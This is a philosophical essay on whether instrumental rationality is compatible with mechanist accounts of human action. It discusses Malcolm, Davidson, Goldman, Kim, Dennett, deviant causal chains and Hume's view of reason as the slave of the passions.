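# Instrumental Rationality and Mechanist Accounts of Human Action

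## What does it mean to separate instrumental rationality from mechanism?

Instrumental rationality is taking suitable means to one's ends. In an example from Way (2012), *Rationality, instrumental*, someone who decides to give up smoking is rational to stop buying cigarettes and irrational to take no steps at all. Philosophers generally treat instrumental rationality as part of practical reason, the capacity to work out by reflection what to do, and some have held that it is the only part.

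*The Conceivability of Mechanism* (Malcolm, 1968) defines mechanism as the view that every human movement not due to outside force has a complete physical explanation that mentions no purpose. This view is in tension with the idea of instrumental rationality. People routinely explain one another's behaviour by its purposes, but if nerves and muscles already account for every movement, it is not obvious what is left for purposes to explain, or whether reasoning about means is more than one causal process among others. To separate instrumental rationality from mechanism is to ask whether someone can use the concept of instrumental rationality without accepting mechanism, and whether the concept would still apply to anything if mechanism were true.

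A woman intends to catch a train and believes that she will catch it only if she leaves now, but she stays in her chair. She has not lost track of the time or changed her mind about the trip, and nobody is holding her there.

Her end is to catch the train. An end here is something an agent intends to do or bring about, rather than merely wishes for. If she only liked the thought of a day by the sea, it would not be odd for her to stay home. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Instrumental Rationality* (2013) makes the same point with someone who would like to own a BMW but does not intend to take a job that would pay for one. A means is an action that causes, helps make up, or clears the way for an end. Flicking a switch causes a room to light up, playing one measure helps make up the playing of a sonata, and registering for a conference clears the way to attending it. Leaving the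 house is most like registering, because it does not put the woman on the train but she cannot board without it.

### Three things called instrumental rationality

Suppose first that she had got up and gone. Anyone who knew her would say she left because she wanted to catch the train and thought she had to leave to do so. This is a purposive explanation, which explains behaviour by what the agent was trying to achieve and how she thought she could achieve it. Malcolm gave such explanations a general form. If an agent has a goal and believes that a certain behaviour is necessary for it, the agent will behave that way provided there are no countervailing factors. This agent had the goal and the belief, and there were no countervailing factors, so the agent behaved that way. Malcolm's example is a man who climbs a ladder because the wind has blown his hat onto a roof. Malcolm thought that the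 proviso makes the general premise true by virtue of its meaning. On this view, if the man knew a ladder was there, feared nothing and met no obstacle, but still did not climb, he did not want his hat back.

"Instrumental rationality" can be a name for this explanatory pattern. Applying the pattern to the woman in the chair gives us several possible diagnoses but no criticism of her. She may not really intend to catch the train, she may not really believe that she must leave now, or some dread of the journey may be stopping her. Malcolm considered a youth who says he wants a career as a trapeze artist and believes that this takes daily exercise, but often skips it out of laziness. We might have to know him very well to say which diagnosis fits, and Malcolm allowed that sometimes there may be no right answer.

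Many philosophers would instead say that the woman has the end and the belief, but that her attitudes do not fit together. On their view, she violates the instrumental principle, which requires an agent who intends an end and believes that a certain means is necessary to intend the means or give up the end or the belief. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Structural Rationality* (2023) describes a very similar case, in which a person intends to shop for groceries today and believes that this requires getting on a bike now, but does not intend to get on the bike.

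The woman in the example is incoherent only because three conditions hold. First, she believes that leaving now is necessary. If she thought a taxi in twenty minutes would also get her to the platform, she could decline to leave now without incoherence. Second, intending the means is itself necessary. A dentist who intends to pull a tooth and knows that it will hurt need not intend the pain, because the pain will come anyway, but does have to intend to use the instruments. Third, she cannot put off forming the intention, whereas a beginning doctoral student need not yet intend to submit the final paperwork, because she can trust herself to do so when the day comes. Joseph Raz has pointed out that, once these conditions are added, real opportunities for instrumental incoherence may turn out to be rare.

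Where the conditions do hold, an observer can find the incoherence without knowing much else, such as where the train is going or whether the trip is worth making. If she is travelling to rob her brother, she could become coherent either by setting off or by dropping the plan, and the instrumental principle as stated above is neutral between the two. Philosophers call this a "wide-scope" formulation. On a narrower one, anyone who intended a robbery would be required to intend whatever was necessary to carry it out. That is hard to accept if such requirements settle what people ought to do, because merely planning a wicked act could then make it something the planner ought to do.

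A requirement also differs from an explanatory pattern in that an agent must be able to violate it (the error condition). Malcolm's premise fails this condition because anyone who seems to be a counterexample turns out to lack the goal or the belief, or to face an obstacle. One can therefore accept the pattern and doubt the requirement. In *Against All Reason?*, Stephen Finlay sets two tests for an instrumental norm. It must be reasonable to expect agents to comply with the norm, and it must be possible for them not to. He finds no version that passes both.

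The term also has a use that concerns the woman's reasons more than her attitudes. If she has reason to catch the train, she therefore has reason to do what catching it takes. Philosophers say that reasons "transmit" from ends to means. A person can be incoherent without ignoring a transmitted reason, and the reverse is also possible. Suppose the railway has cancelled the train and she has not heard. On many views she now has no reason to leave, yet she is just as incoherent as before if she still intends to catch it and does not get up. Suppose instead that her father is dying at the other end of the line and she has callously given up the trip. Her attitudes are now coherent, but if his need is a reason to catch the train whatever she wants, it is also a reason to get up.

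How reasons for an end carry over to the means is unsettled. Someone who ought to take a job in Alaska could fly there or travel free on a merchant ship. If the flight costs more than the job pays, flying would be enough to achieve the end but would not be what the person ought to do. Frank Jackson and Robert Pargetter's Professor Procrastinate ought to review a book, but would very probably never write the review if he accepted the commission. It is doubtful that all of his reason for reviewing the book carries over to accepting. Similarly, if the woman would almost certainly stop at a café and miss her train after going out the door, her reason to leave is weaker, but she is no less incoherent while she stays in her chair.

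### The compatibility, sufficiency and dependence questions

A mechanist explanation of the woman's action would describe the state of her nerves and muscles without referring to a train. It would also leave out her conceptual capacities to think of an end as an end and to judge that one thing brings about another. She exercises both when she thinks of catching the train as her aim and judges that leaving now is the only way to do it. A compass needle swings north without doing either. Whether instrumental rationality is independent of mechanism depends on how these capacities, and the physical processes that underlie them, are related to taking means to an end.

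The *compatibility question* is whether behaviour that has a complete physical explanation can also be a means someone takes to an end. Malcolm thought that if a woman's physiology fully explained her walk to the station, she did not walk there in order to catch the train.

The *sufficiency question* is whether an agent's concepts, beliefs, desires and causal make-up settle everything about its instrumental rationality. The answer may depend on what "instrumental rationality" means. Ralph Wedgwood and John Broome hold that an agent's rationality cannot change unless its mental states do. In Broome's example, Lois has a piece of fish in front of her that contains salmonella. She has a decisive reason not to eat it, but she does not know about the salmonella, so she is not irrational if she eats it. Similarly, the cancellation of the train changes what the woman has reason to do but not how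 rational she is. A full description of her mind could therefore settle whether her attitudes cohere without settling what she has reason to do. It might also fail to explain why incoherence is a fault, and someone who wants that explained will not accept that the description settles everything.

The *dependence question* is whether the concept of instrumental rationality makes sense only within a mechanist picture of action. People used the phrase "in order to" competently before anyone had a theory of nerves, which counts against this dependence. But if an intention is just an inner cause that, together with a belief, moves the body, then a person might suppose that talk of means and ends is ultimately about a mechanism.

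These questions leave room for many positions. Malcolm's no on compatibility commits him to a no on dependence, since a concept that would apply to nothing if mechanism were true can hardly need mechanism in order to make sense. Another philosopher might answer yes on compatibility but no on sufficiency, holding that the woman's body is an entirely physical system and that she walks to the station on purpose, but that her reasons for going lie in what awaits her there. Somebody else could answer yes to both and still deny dependence, arguing that a person can master the concept without any opinion about physiology. Answering yes on dependence and no on compatibility looks unstable, because instrumental rationality would then be a concept that made sense only if we supposed that nothing fell under it.

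### Physical dependence and conceptual analysis

Much confusion in this area comes from conflating the claim that everything about an agent depends on its physical state with the claim that the concept of rationality can be analysed in physical terms.

Philosophers usually make the dependence claim exact through supervenience. One set of properties supervenes on another when there can be no difference in the first without a difference in the second. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supervenience* (2005) illustrates this with a forger who copies an El Greco down to the last molecule. The copy must have the same arrangement of colours and shapes as the original, because that arrangement supervenes on the molecules. It need not fetch the same price at auction, because price also depends on history. If rationality supervenes on the physical, and the woman had a physical duplicate with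 a duplicate past, room and railway outside, then either both women would be irrational or neither would be. A person could know this without knowing how to define "irrational" in the language of physics.

In *Mental Events* (1970), the paper that brought supervenience into the philosophy of mind, Donald Davidson wrote that dependence of the mental on the physical "does not entail reducibility through law or definition". He compared this to truth in a formal language. Once the language is fixed, two sentences with exactly the same syntax cannot differ in truth. Yet Alfred Tarski proved that a consistent and sufficiently rich language contains no syntactic predicate that applies to all and only its true sentences. Davidson warned against pressing the comparison too hard, because there may be some enormously long physical description that happens to fit exactly the events of a given mental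 kind. But that description would be a list, and nobody would have grounds for treating it as a law or a definition.

His evidence that no definition will be found was that attempts at one keep failing. A definition, without mental words, of a man's believing that there is life on Mars might begin with his producing the sound "yes" on hearing the sounds of the question. But that shows belief only if he understands English, produced the sound intentionally, and took what he heard as a question, so each repair adds another mental condition. Attempts to define intending to catch a train meet the same problem. If the definition is that a person moves towards the station as the departure time approaches, it fails for someone who thinks the clock is fast, someone who is wrong about where the station is, and the woman in the chair, who has the intention but does not move.

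Davidson traced the failures to the way people ascribe attitudes. Nobody could assign lengths to objects if *a* could be longer than *b*, and *b* longer than *c*, without *a* being longer than *c*. Similarly, he argued, people can ascribe beliefs and intentions to a person only by finding a largely coherent pattern among them. The woman's lapse counts as a lapse because so much else about her makes sense. Physical descriptions don't have to meet this standard of coherence, so Davidson denied that strict laws could link mental and physical descriptions, even though he held that every mental event that causes or results from a physical event is itself physical.

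Davidson held that the concepts a person has can't be separated from how she uses them in believing, desiring and intending. On this view, we can credit the woman with the concept of a means only if we have already found that she often takes means to her ends. If that is right, the thesis that concepts plus mechanism are enough for instrumental rationality is less informative than it sounds, because having the concepts already involves some of that rationality.

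Dependence is the weaker claim, since any successful analysis would entail supervenience. It is also less controversial. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on supervenience, almost everyone accepts some version of the supervenience of the mental on the physical, even philosophers who think that mind and body are distinct things. They disagree about whether a mental difference without a physical one is ruled out only by the laws of nature or is impossible outright.

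The serious dispute is over analysis, though hardly anyone defends it as crude word-for-word translation. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on physicalism, no physicalist since before J. J. C. Smart's work of 1959 has held without qualification that mental terms are analysable in physical ones. Smart used "topic-neutral" terms, which are neither mental nor physical. Frank Jackson has argued that someone who knew all the physical truths could in principle work out the rest by reasoning alone. Schmitt and Schroeder (2009) report in *supervenience arguments under relaxed assumptions* that Jackson and Jaegwon Kim both argued that suitably strict forms of supervenience are enough for reduction. Even that would not provide a definition, because one property can necessarily depend on another without anyone being able to discover the connection by reflecting on the concepts.

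Philosophers divide along similar lines over truths about reasons. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Practical Reason*, some who believe there are facts about what people have reason to do take these facts to be irreducible, while others, including Jackson and Michael Smith, think they ultimately reduce to the kind of facts natural science can investigate. Both camps can agree that the woman's physical duplicate, in duplicate surroundings, has the same reasons she has.

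Physical dependence does not amount to mechanism either. An emergentist holds that physical facts necessitate mental facts but that the two are distinct. If the emergentist adds that a person's intention helps to move her legs as something over and above her neurons, the resulting view combines dependence with a denial of mechanism. Charles Taylor raised a related doubt in *How is mechanism conceivable?*, asking whether a neurophysiological account of human behaviour has to be mechanist.

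Most accounts of instrumental rationality belong to one of three families. Humeans hold that desire supplies the ends and reason contributes knowledge of what causes what. Kantians hold that willing an end already commits a person to the means, and Christine Korsgaard, in *The Normativity of Instrumental Reason*, adds that there can be no requirement to take means unless there are also norms for adopting ends. Action-first philosophers, including Sergio Tenenbaum in *Rational Powers in Action I*, begin from intentional action rather than momentary states of mind. In the case of the woman in the chair, a Humean will look for whatever has kept her desire and belief from moving her, and a Kantian will say that she is failing a commitment of her own. An action-first philosopher will ask whether she is already engaged in catching a train, which includes leaving the house as a step.

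## Can one movement have both a purpose and a complete physical cause?

The man on the ladder climbs because he wants his hat. His legs move because his muscles contract, and his muscles contract because of earlier events in his nerves and brain. Most people would accept both explanations, but Malcolm argued that they have to choose between them if the physical explanation is complete.

Malcolm argued that purposive explanations rest on a principle that is true a priori, knowable without observing how anyone behaves, whereas neural explanations rest on laws that observation could refute. Neural discoveries therefore cannot disprove the purposive principle, but they could show that it applies to nobody. Malcolm thought a complete neural theory would show this, because the nerves of a man climbing a ladder would move him up it whatever he intended. Since asserting something is an intentional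 act, he concluded that nobody could coherently assert that mechanism is true.

### The purposive principle and the neural law

In Malcolm's account, a neural explanation has the same outward form as a purposive one. Its general premise is that whenever an organism with a certain structure is in a certain neural state, it makes a certain movement. This organism had that structure and was in that state, so it made the movement. The premise needs the proviso that nothing prevents the movement, because an arm will not rise if it is broken or tied down. But in a neural explanation, the proviso does not make the premise true by virtue of its meaning, because the description of a brain state does not imply that an arm will go up, however many obstacles we exclude.

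Malcolm inferred that neural laws cannot be more basic than the purposive principle. He explained "more basic" using hunger. Going without food long enough makes people hungry, but only because it starves the body's cells. If the cells did not starve, the fast would not produce hunger, and if they starved for some other reason, hunger would follow anyway. The link between fasting and hunger therefore depends on the link between starved cells and hunger. The purposive principle cannot depend on a neural law in this way, because it holds whatever the neural laws are.

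This may be right about the principle, but it does not follow that the people it applies to are independent of neural laws. In *Actions, Reasons, and Causes* (1963), the first of his *Essays on Actions and Events* (2001), Davidson compared wanting something with being soluble in water. If a sugar lump is soluble and someone drops it in water, the meaning of "soluble" guarantees that it will dissolve. That needs no chemical explanation, but a chemist can still explain why sugar is soluble by describing its crystalline structure. Similarly, a neural theory could leave the purposive principle alone and still explain why this man wants his hat. Davidson thought the comparison imperfect, because solubility has a single test, whereas a desire also shows itself in feelings and in actions for which it is not the reason.

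Some of Malcolm's contemporaries went further and argued from the a priori link that a want cannot cause the action it explains, because a cause must be logically distinct from its effect. Malcolm did not rely on this argument, which he thought stipulated a special use of the word "cause". Davidson replied to it that whether a causal statement is a priori depends on how it describes the events. "The cause of the fire caused the fire" is true by logic alone, but the fire still had a cause.

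Davidson made a similar point about laws. Suppose that a hurricane reported on page 5 of Tuesday's *Times* causes a catastrophe reported on page 13 of Wednesday's *Tribune*. Any precise law covering these events would describe them in other terms, not as events reported on those pages or even as a hurricane and a catastrophe. A want can therefore cause an action even if the only strict law that covers the two describes them as physical events.

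It is also doubtful that the purposive principle is a priori in the form Malcolm needed. In *Freedom to Act* (1973), a later essay in the same collection, Davidson discussed a similar principle that Paul Churchland had proposed as a law. Under Churchland's principle, a person will do something if he wants a result, believes that doing it is a way to get that result and that there is no better way, has no overriding want, and knows how to do it and is able to. Davidson replied that someone could meet all these conditions and still not act, because he might fail to put the want and the belief together, just as people fail to draw conclusions that follow from their beliefs. The woman who stays in her chair while her train leaves may be an example.

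Malcolm could count her failure to put the two together as a countervailing factor. But he himself pointed out that a neural law would become a tautology if we counted the hand's failure to move as a countervailing factor. The purposive principle runs the same risk if every lapse in reasoning counts as one, because we would then have ruled out exceptions by definition.

### Does a sufficient neural cause make the intention idle?

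To show that the two explanations conflict, Malcolm also needed the claim that if neural events are sufficient for the man's movements, he would have climbed the ladder in exactly the same way without any intention of getting his hat.

Malcolm supported the claim with a story about a door. A man turns a doorknob just as a hidden electric mechanism opens the door. Turning the knob has no effect, so we cannot say that he opened the door. If another mechanism turned the knob independently of his hand, he did not turn the knob either. He might still say that he moved his hand, but a complete neural theory explains that movement too, without reference to his intention. Malcolm admitted that the cases differ. Turning a knob is an action that normally opens a door, but a person usually performs no further action to make his own hand move, so the neural mechanism could bypass only the man's intention.

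The door story is convincing because the electric mechanism would have opened the door whatever the man did with the knob. Alvin Goldman, who replied to Malcolm in 1969, denied that the same holds for brains. He agreed that, except where there is a backup cause, a desire can cause behaviour only if the behaviour would not have happened without it, but he denied that a sufficient neural state makes the desire unnecessary. A neural state is sufficient if the behaviour follows when the state is present. Whether the behaviour would have happened without the desire depends on whether the neural state would still have been there. If that state never occurs without the desire, a man who did not want his hat would have been in a different neural state and would have stayed on the ground.

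Goldman's objection shows that Malcolm's conclusion does not follow from sufficiency alone. Malcolm had anticipated that a mechanist might tie the intention to the neural state, and considered three theories that would do so.

An identity theorist holds that the man's intention is the neural condition that moves him. Malcolm replied that it makes no sense to ask where in the brain an intention is located. If the theorist speaks instead of the event of having the intention, he must explain how having an intention and being in a neural state could be one property rather than two that always occur together. Malcolm thought any such explanation would fail.

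An epiphenomenalist holds that the neural condition causes both the intention and the movement, while the intention causes nothing. Malcolm objected that the link between intending and doing would then be a coincidence of nature, and we could conceive of everyone always doing what they intended not to do. He thought this was absurd.

A logical behaviourist defines a man's intention to climb as his preparatory gestures and words together with the climb itself. But a man can intend to climb and then stop because it occurs to him that he will look ridiculous. Any definition would have to allow for such cases, which are endless, and describing them involves referring to what people want and believe.

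Malcolm's objections to epiphenomenalism and behaviourism are strong. His objection to the identity theory is weaker, because it assumes that identifying two events means identifying two properties. Davidson's view that particular mental events are physical does not require this, because it allows that no single type of neural event occurs whenever anyone wants a hat. Douglas Long made a similarly modest reply to Malcolm in *Agents, Mechanisms, and Other Minds*. If people consist entirely of physical parts, the man's desire for his hat plausibly corresponds to some complex arrangement of those parts on this occasion. If he had not wanted it, some of the physical events that moved his legs would not have happened.

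There are also unusual cases in which Malcolm's claim about what would have happened is true and the movement is still an action. Suppose that if the man had not wanted his hat, a strange seizure would have made his limbs move in exactly the same way. He did want his hat, so he had no seizure, and he climbed. Davidson argued that something still depends on the agent here. The man's body would have made the same movements either way, but only his own wants and beliefs could make them intentional.

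### Reasons as causes

A simpler way to avoid the conflict would be to deny that purposes and neural causes explain the same thing. A. I. Melden held that neural causes explain bodily movements while reasons explain actions, and that the two kinds of explanation belong to separate bodies of discourse that have no bearing on each other. Malcolm rejected this view because the man's action on the ladder includes the movement of his legs, and if the purposive explanation is true, his legs would not have moved as they did without his purpose.

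Davidson also rejected it, because he thought that Melden's view could not explain what "because" means when we say that someone acted because of a reason. A man may want to lose weight and think that exercise will help, yet be exercising only because a friend asked him to come along. His desire and belief would make sense of what he is doing, but they are not why he does it. Davidson used the term "primary reason" for a favourable attitude towards some kind of action together with the belief that one's action is of that kind. He argued that a primary reason explains an action only if it causes the action. Without causation, nobody had a good account of the difference between having a reason while acting and acting for that reason.

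Davidson described someone who poisons a suffering man, wanting to spare him pain but also wanting him out of the way. Either want would make sense of the act, and the poisoner could be wrong about which one moved him.

According to *Reasons, Actions, and the Will*, many philosophers were convinced when Davidson wrote that reasons could not cause anything. His essay did the most to overturn that consensus, and the dominant view in the philosophy of action is now that reasons are causes.

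Malcolm allowed that, in a broad sense of "cause", wanting the hat causes the man to climb, and that an intention formed earlier can cause a later action. But a driver who suddenly brakes has no earlier intention to brake. Malcolm argued that the intention in such a case is part of what makes the braking an action, so it cannot also be the cause. Davidson's discussion of a driver who signals a turn suggests an answer. Because the driver already wants to get where he is going, noticing that his turn is coming up can cause him to signal, even though he never formed a separate intention to do so. Noticing an obstacle could likewise cause a driver to brake.

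If reasons are causes, however, they seem to compete with neural causes. Jaegwon Kim's *Mechanism, Purpose, and Explanatory Exclusion* (1993) reopened the dispute between Malcolm and Goldman for this reason, defending the principle that no event can have more than one complete and independent explanation. Kim accepted that the same behaviour can have both a purposive and a neural explanation, but the principle implies that at least one of them must be incomplete or depend on the other. He thought we must regard a reason's power to cause a movement as dependent on that of its physical correlate, and that the puzzle remains until someone explains how the reason and its correlate are related.

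Kim's demand exposes a gap in Goldman's reply. Even if epiphenomenalism were true, the man would not have climbed without the intention, because the same neural state causes both. Similarly, it may be true that a storm would not have come if the barometer had not fallen, but the barometer's fall does not cause the storm. A compatibilist therefore has to show more than that the desire and the movement occur together. If the man's coming to want his hat is itself one of the physical events that lead to the climb, as Davidson thought, there are not two independent causes to compete. Philosophers still argue about whether this kind of exclusion is a real problem. *Exclusion Excluded* describes a debate about whether it can arise for interventionists, who hold roughly that one thing causes another if changing the first would be a way of changing the second.

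Long thought that the competition between purpose and physical cause was an illusion. One cause competes with another, he argued, only if it could intelligibly have produced the effect instead. A push from outside, rather than his nerves, could have moved the man's hand, but an intention, considered just as an intention, could not, because muscles and brain cells cannot understand what someone intends. So nobody should expect to find a gap in the nervous system where the intention intervenes. But saying only that intentions belong to another level does not answer Davidson's question about what makes one of a person's several reasons the one he acted on. Long's own suggestion that the want corresponds to some physical arrangement provides an answer.

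### Neural accounts that are not mechanist, and the intentional stance

In *How is mechanism conceivable?* Charles Taylor described a conflict within common sense. It seems natural to expect that body chemistry and neurophysiology can explain us without limit. It seems just as natural that these explanations will be mechanist, especially since rival approaches such as vitalism, which posits a special principle of life, have been unproductive. Yet we are also alarmed by what a mechanist explanation would show about us.

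Taylor's middle position is that a neural account of behaviour need not be mechanist. Scientists might find, for example, that the brain states of people who reach for hats have little in common except that each person is trying to get a hat. A theory that had to group brain states this way would be about nerves throughout, but it would still mention purposes. Whether the true theory is like this is an empirical question. If Taylor is right, neuroscientists could explain every movement without establishing mechanism in Malcolm's sense.

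But Taylor was close to Malcolm on what would follow if the true theory did leave purposes out. As Long reports, Taylor thought that our ordinary concepts of action would then no longer apply to us without a change of meaning. He compared this case to a mechanical dog built to chase rabbits. Because we can explain the dog's movements without the concept of purpose, Taylor concluded that they have no real purpose. Long replied that the dog fails to act because it is a device with no experience, not because its movements can be explained mechanically. On his view, nothing similar follows about a person whose movements have an equally complete explanation.

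Daniel Dennett argued that explaining an action by its purpose is compatible even with a physical theory that mentions no purposes. His *Mechanism and Responsibility* (1973) distinguishes three "stances" for predicting what a system will do. In one of his examples, someone asks whether a desk calculator will give 108 as the product of 18 and 6. We can do the multiplication ourselves and answer yes, assuming that the machine gives correct answers. This kind of assumption belongs to the *intentional stance*, in which we predict what a system will do by working out what it would be reasonable to do. If the owner adds that his wife designed the calculator and is no mathematician, we have to take the *design stance* and study her blueprints. If he has just dropped it, we have to take the *physical stance*, examining its actual condition and applying the laws of nature.

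When we turn to the calculator's blueprints or circuits, we stop assuming that it will get the sum right, but we do not assume that it will get it wrong. Dennett argued that Malcolm and others had confused explanations that do not mention rationality with explanations that deny it. He thought people make this mistake because they usually meet physical explanations of behaviour when something has broken down. If a doctor shows that an epileptic discharge made a man's leg shoot out, we stop calling the movement a well-aimed kick. But if, instead of this short explanation, a physiologist gave us twenty volumes on the design of the man's whole system for controlling behaviour, we would have no similar reason to conclude that he never kicks anyone on purpose.

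Alasdair MacIntyre had given a different argument for the conflict. He held that behaviour is rational only if relevant considerations can influence it. If giving a man a new argument is both necessary and sufficient to change his mind, there can be no other sufficient condition, such as the state of his glands. Dennett answered that presenting an argument is itself a physical event, which sends waves through the air, moves the listener's eardrums and affects his brain. A complete causal history of someone's behaviour does not show that nobody could have talked him out of it, because an attempt would have changed that history.

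Dennett found some truth in MacIntyre's worry. The digger wasp *Sphex* paralyses a cricket, drags it to the entrance of her burrow and goes inside to inspect. If an experimenter moves the cricket a few inches during the inspection, she drags it back to the entrance and inspects again. One wasp did this forty times. Dennett thought that any finite mechanism must fail somewhere in this way, however much its designers improve it, but he concluded only that people are imperfectly rational. In *Tropism and Equivocation*, Strander objected that Dennett had misread MacIntyre, who required that *some* relevant consideration be able to influence behaviour, not that *every* one be able to. If Strander is right, the better answer to MacIntyre is that arguments have physical effects.

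Dennett's case shows that two kinds of explanation do not contradict each other, but it shows less about how the man's wanting his hat is connected to his climbing. Dennett deliberately left aside whether a desire could be identical with a physical event, and he held that the intentional stance succeeds if it yields good predictions, whether or not the system really has beliefs. Malcolm had asked whether the man's purpose accounts for his movement, and someone who finds the intentional stance useful could still doubt that the purpose does.

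### Deviant causal chains

In an example of Dennett's, someone creeps up behind a man and yells "flinch, please!" in his ear, and the man flinches. The yell causes the requested movement, but the man has not complied with a request. The sound bypasses the process by which a person normally hears a request, understands it and acts on it.

Davidson found that the same thing can happen between a person's own reasons and his movements. A climber is holding another man on a rope. He wants to be rid of the weight and the danger, and he knows that loosening his hold would achieve this. This want and belief unnerve him so much that his hands loosen and the other man falls. He never chose to let go, and he did not do it intentionally.

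The climber wanted something and knew that a certain movement would achieve it, and this desire and belief caused the movement. Yet he did not make the movement as a means to his end. A movement can therefore be caused by the right belief and desire without being an action. They must also cause it in the right way, and here they caused it by unnerving him. His hands would have trembled just the same if the belief had been terrifying for some other reason and had not shown him how to get what he wanted. Philosophers call such a sequence a "deviant causal chain".

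A causal chain can also go wrong outside the body. In a case that Davidson took from Daniel Bennett, a man shoots at his victim and misses, but the noise stampedes a herd of wild pigs, which trample the victim to death. The gunman meant to kill him and caused his death by trying to, but it is doubtful that he killed him intentionally. David Armstrong proposed that the chain of events must at least roughly match the agent's reasoning about how he would succeed. The gunman reasoned that pulling the trigger would send a bullet into the victim's body, and the stampede was not part of that reasoning.

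Armstrong's proposal deals with the pigs but not with the climber. The climber's case goes wrong earlier, in how his want and belief make his hands open, and everything after that happens just as it would have if he had planned it. Davidson considered adding a step in which the want and the belief make the climber want to loosen his hold. But they might produce this new want by making him lose his nerve, or the new want might loosen his hold in the same way. Goldman had proposed a law that anyone who wants to do a simple action, and whom nothing prevents, will do it. Davidson objected that the want might still produce the movement in a way that made it unintentional.

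Causal theorists have since tried to specify the right way for an intention to cause a movement. Some require that the intention cause the movement directly, with no attack of nerves in between. Others require the movement to be sensitive to what the agent intends. Christopher Peacocke proposed a condition of this kind in *Holistic Explanation* (1979). If the climber had intended to let the rope out slowly with his left hand, his panic would not have made him move that way, but in a normal action he would have.

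Sensitivity handles the climber well, but it seems to admit other odd cases. A technician might read a paralysed man's intentions and stimulate his muscles to match them. The man's movements would then follow his intentions in every detail, but it would be unclear whether he or the technician was moving his arm. A causal theorist can exclude causal chains that pass through another person's decisions, but must then explain why the technician makes a difference when an artificial nerve doing the same job would not.

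In 1963 Davidson looked forward to a statement of sufficient conditions for intentional action, but ten years later he wrote that he despaired of spelling out how attitudes must cause actions. He still held that acting for a reason involves causation and that freedom to act is a causal power, but he denied that anyone could define either without using the notion of intention. Other philosophers, including those who follow G. E. M. Anscombe's account of intention, take this problem as a reason to start from action instead.

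Deviant chains do not show that purposes and physical causes are incompatible. The climber's slip and a deliberate release could each have a complete physical explanation, and the two explanations would differ. However, checking that a suitable want and belief were among the causes of a release is not enough to identify it as deliberate.

### Asserting mechanism

Malcolm finally argued that if mechanism rules out doing one thing in order to do another, it also rules out intentional activities that serve no further purpose, because those activities have intentional parts. A man who is painting a wall dips his brush in order to paint it, even if he has no further purpose in painting. If nobody does anything in order to do something else, nobody intentionally paints, walks or talks. Malcolm concluded that anyone who asserts that mechanism is true provides a counterexample to it, because asserting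 it requires intentionally uttering a sentence.

Malcolm added that mechanism does not contradict itself, since the universe might have contained only organisms whose movements had complete neural explanations. He compared asserting mechanism to a man's saying that he is unconscious. The man could have been unconscious, but his saying so proves that he isn't. The cases differ because other people can truly say that the man is unconscious, whereas nobody can assert that mechanism is true of everyone. A speaker can avoid this problem only by exempting himself, which Malcolm considered a form of solipsism. Malcolm also argued that a mechanist could not have rational grounds for his view, because saying something on certain grounds is also something people do intentionally.

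This step cannot support the claim that purposes and complete neural causes are incompatible, because it assumes that claim. If a man's climb can have both a purpose and a complete neural cause, so can the movements of his lips. Dennett pointed out that even if we could not do without the intentional stance, mechanism could still be true of human beings, though we, as persons, could not adopt an exclusively mechanist view of everything. The paradox still works against someone who agrees with Malcolm that mechanism rules out beliefs and intentions but asserts mechanism anyway.

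Malcolm's claim that wants and intentions are conceptually tied to behaviour also survives in a weaker form. A person can fail to act on a want, but it is hard to make sense of creatures whose wants never affect what they do. This rules out reconciling purposes with physical causes by saying that purposes accompany our movements without helping to produce them. Kim's principle retains another of Malcolm's ideas, that a purposive and a neural explanation cannot both be complete and unrelated. But a sufficient neural cause does not imply that the intention had no effect, and without that inference Malcolm has no argument that the man on the ladder was not trying to get his hat.

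Malcolm was unsure of that inference. In a postscript he admitted that he had not proved it impossible for the same movements to have both explanations, and he hoped his paper would provoke a convincing defence of the view that they can. He was still swayed by the way sounds tend to stop seeming like speech when we think of them as having neural causes, especially if we imagine a technician in control. He had earlier described a boy running after a ball and asked what we would think if a technician could produce the same movements by altering the boy's nervous system. But if the boy runs because the technician wants him to, the technician's purpose gives us a rival purposive explanation, and that may be why the boy no longer seems to be chasing the ball. With an ordinary brain, there is no technician whose purposes could displace the boy's.

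## Are desire and causal knowledge enough for instrumental rationality?

Suppose the man on the ladder really does climb to get his hat, even though his nerves and muscles account for every movement he makes. His instrumental rationality may seem to depend on only three things: his desire for the hat, his belief that climbing the ladder will get it, and his disposition to act on such desires and beliefs. If nothing else matters, desire and causal knowledge are enough for instrumental rationality.

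This account explains a lot with few assumptions. The man has no interest in ladders for their own sake, so if he learns that the hat has blown down into the garden, he stops wanting to climb. We need not suppose that he consults a rule about means and ends. He needs only a causal connection between his attitudes and his actions, which a physical system could have. The climber who let go of the rope out of nerves shows that some causal connections are not enough, but a defender of the account can require a reliable disposition rather than a single freak sequence of events.

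### Hume on reason and passion

David Hume gave the classic statement of the account in *Of the influencing motives of the will*, a section of *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40). He set out to prove that reason alone can never move anyone to act and can never oppose a passion in directing the will. By "reason" he meant the discovery of truth and falsehood. His "passions" include desires, aversions, and emotions such as anger.

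Hume recognised two kinds of reasoning and argued that neither produces action by itself. Demonstrative reasoning, as in mathematics, affects what we do only by helping us to judge causes and effects. A merchant, for example, adds up his accounts with someone because he wants to know what sum will pay his debt. We learn what causes what through probable reasoning, but we will not act on this knowledge if we are indifferent to both the cause and the effect. When we expect pleasure or pain from something, we feel drawn to it or averse to it, and the feeling extends to whatever we believe to be its causes and effects, so "the impulse arises not from reason, but is only directed by it".

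Hume thought it followed that reason cannot restrain a passion either, because only a contrary impulse could do that. He concluded that reason "is, and ought only to be the slave of the passions".

Hume also argued separately from the idea that beliefs represent the world and passions do not. A belief can be false, and so contrary to reason, because it can fail to match what it represents. Hume held that being angry, like being thirsty or more than five feet tall, involves no reference to any other object. This seems overstated, since the man on the ladder plainly has a desire *for* something. But Hume needs only the weaker point that wanting a hat does not amount to making a claim that could be false. He inferred that it is not contrary to reason to prefer the destruction of the world to a scratched finger, or even to prefer what one admits is one's own lesser good.

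Hume allowed two senses in which people can call a passion unreasonable. A person may fear or hope for something that does not exist, or may misjudge cause and effect and so choose means insufficient for an end. Even then, Hume added, strictly only the judgement is unreasonable. If we correct the judgement, the passion goes away without a struggle. A man who longs for a fruit because he thinks it delicious stops longing for it when someone convinces him that it is not. Likewise, a person's willing of the means is "only secondary", and he becomes indifferent to them as soon as he discovers that they will not work.

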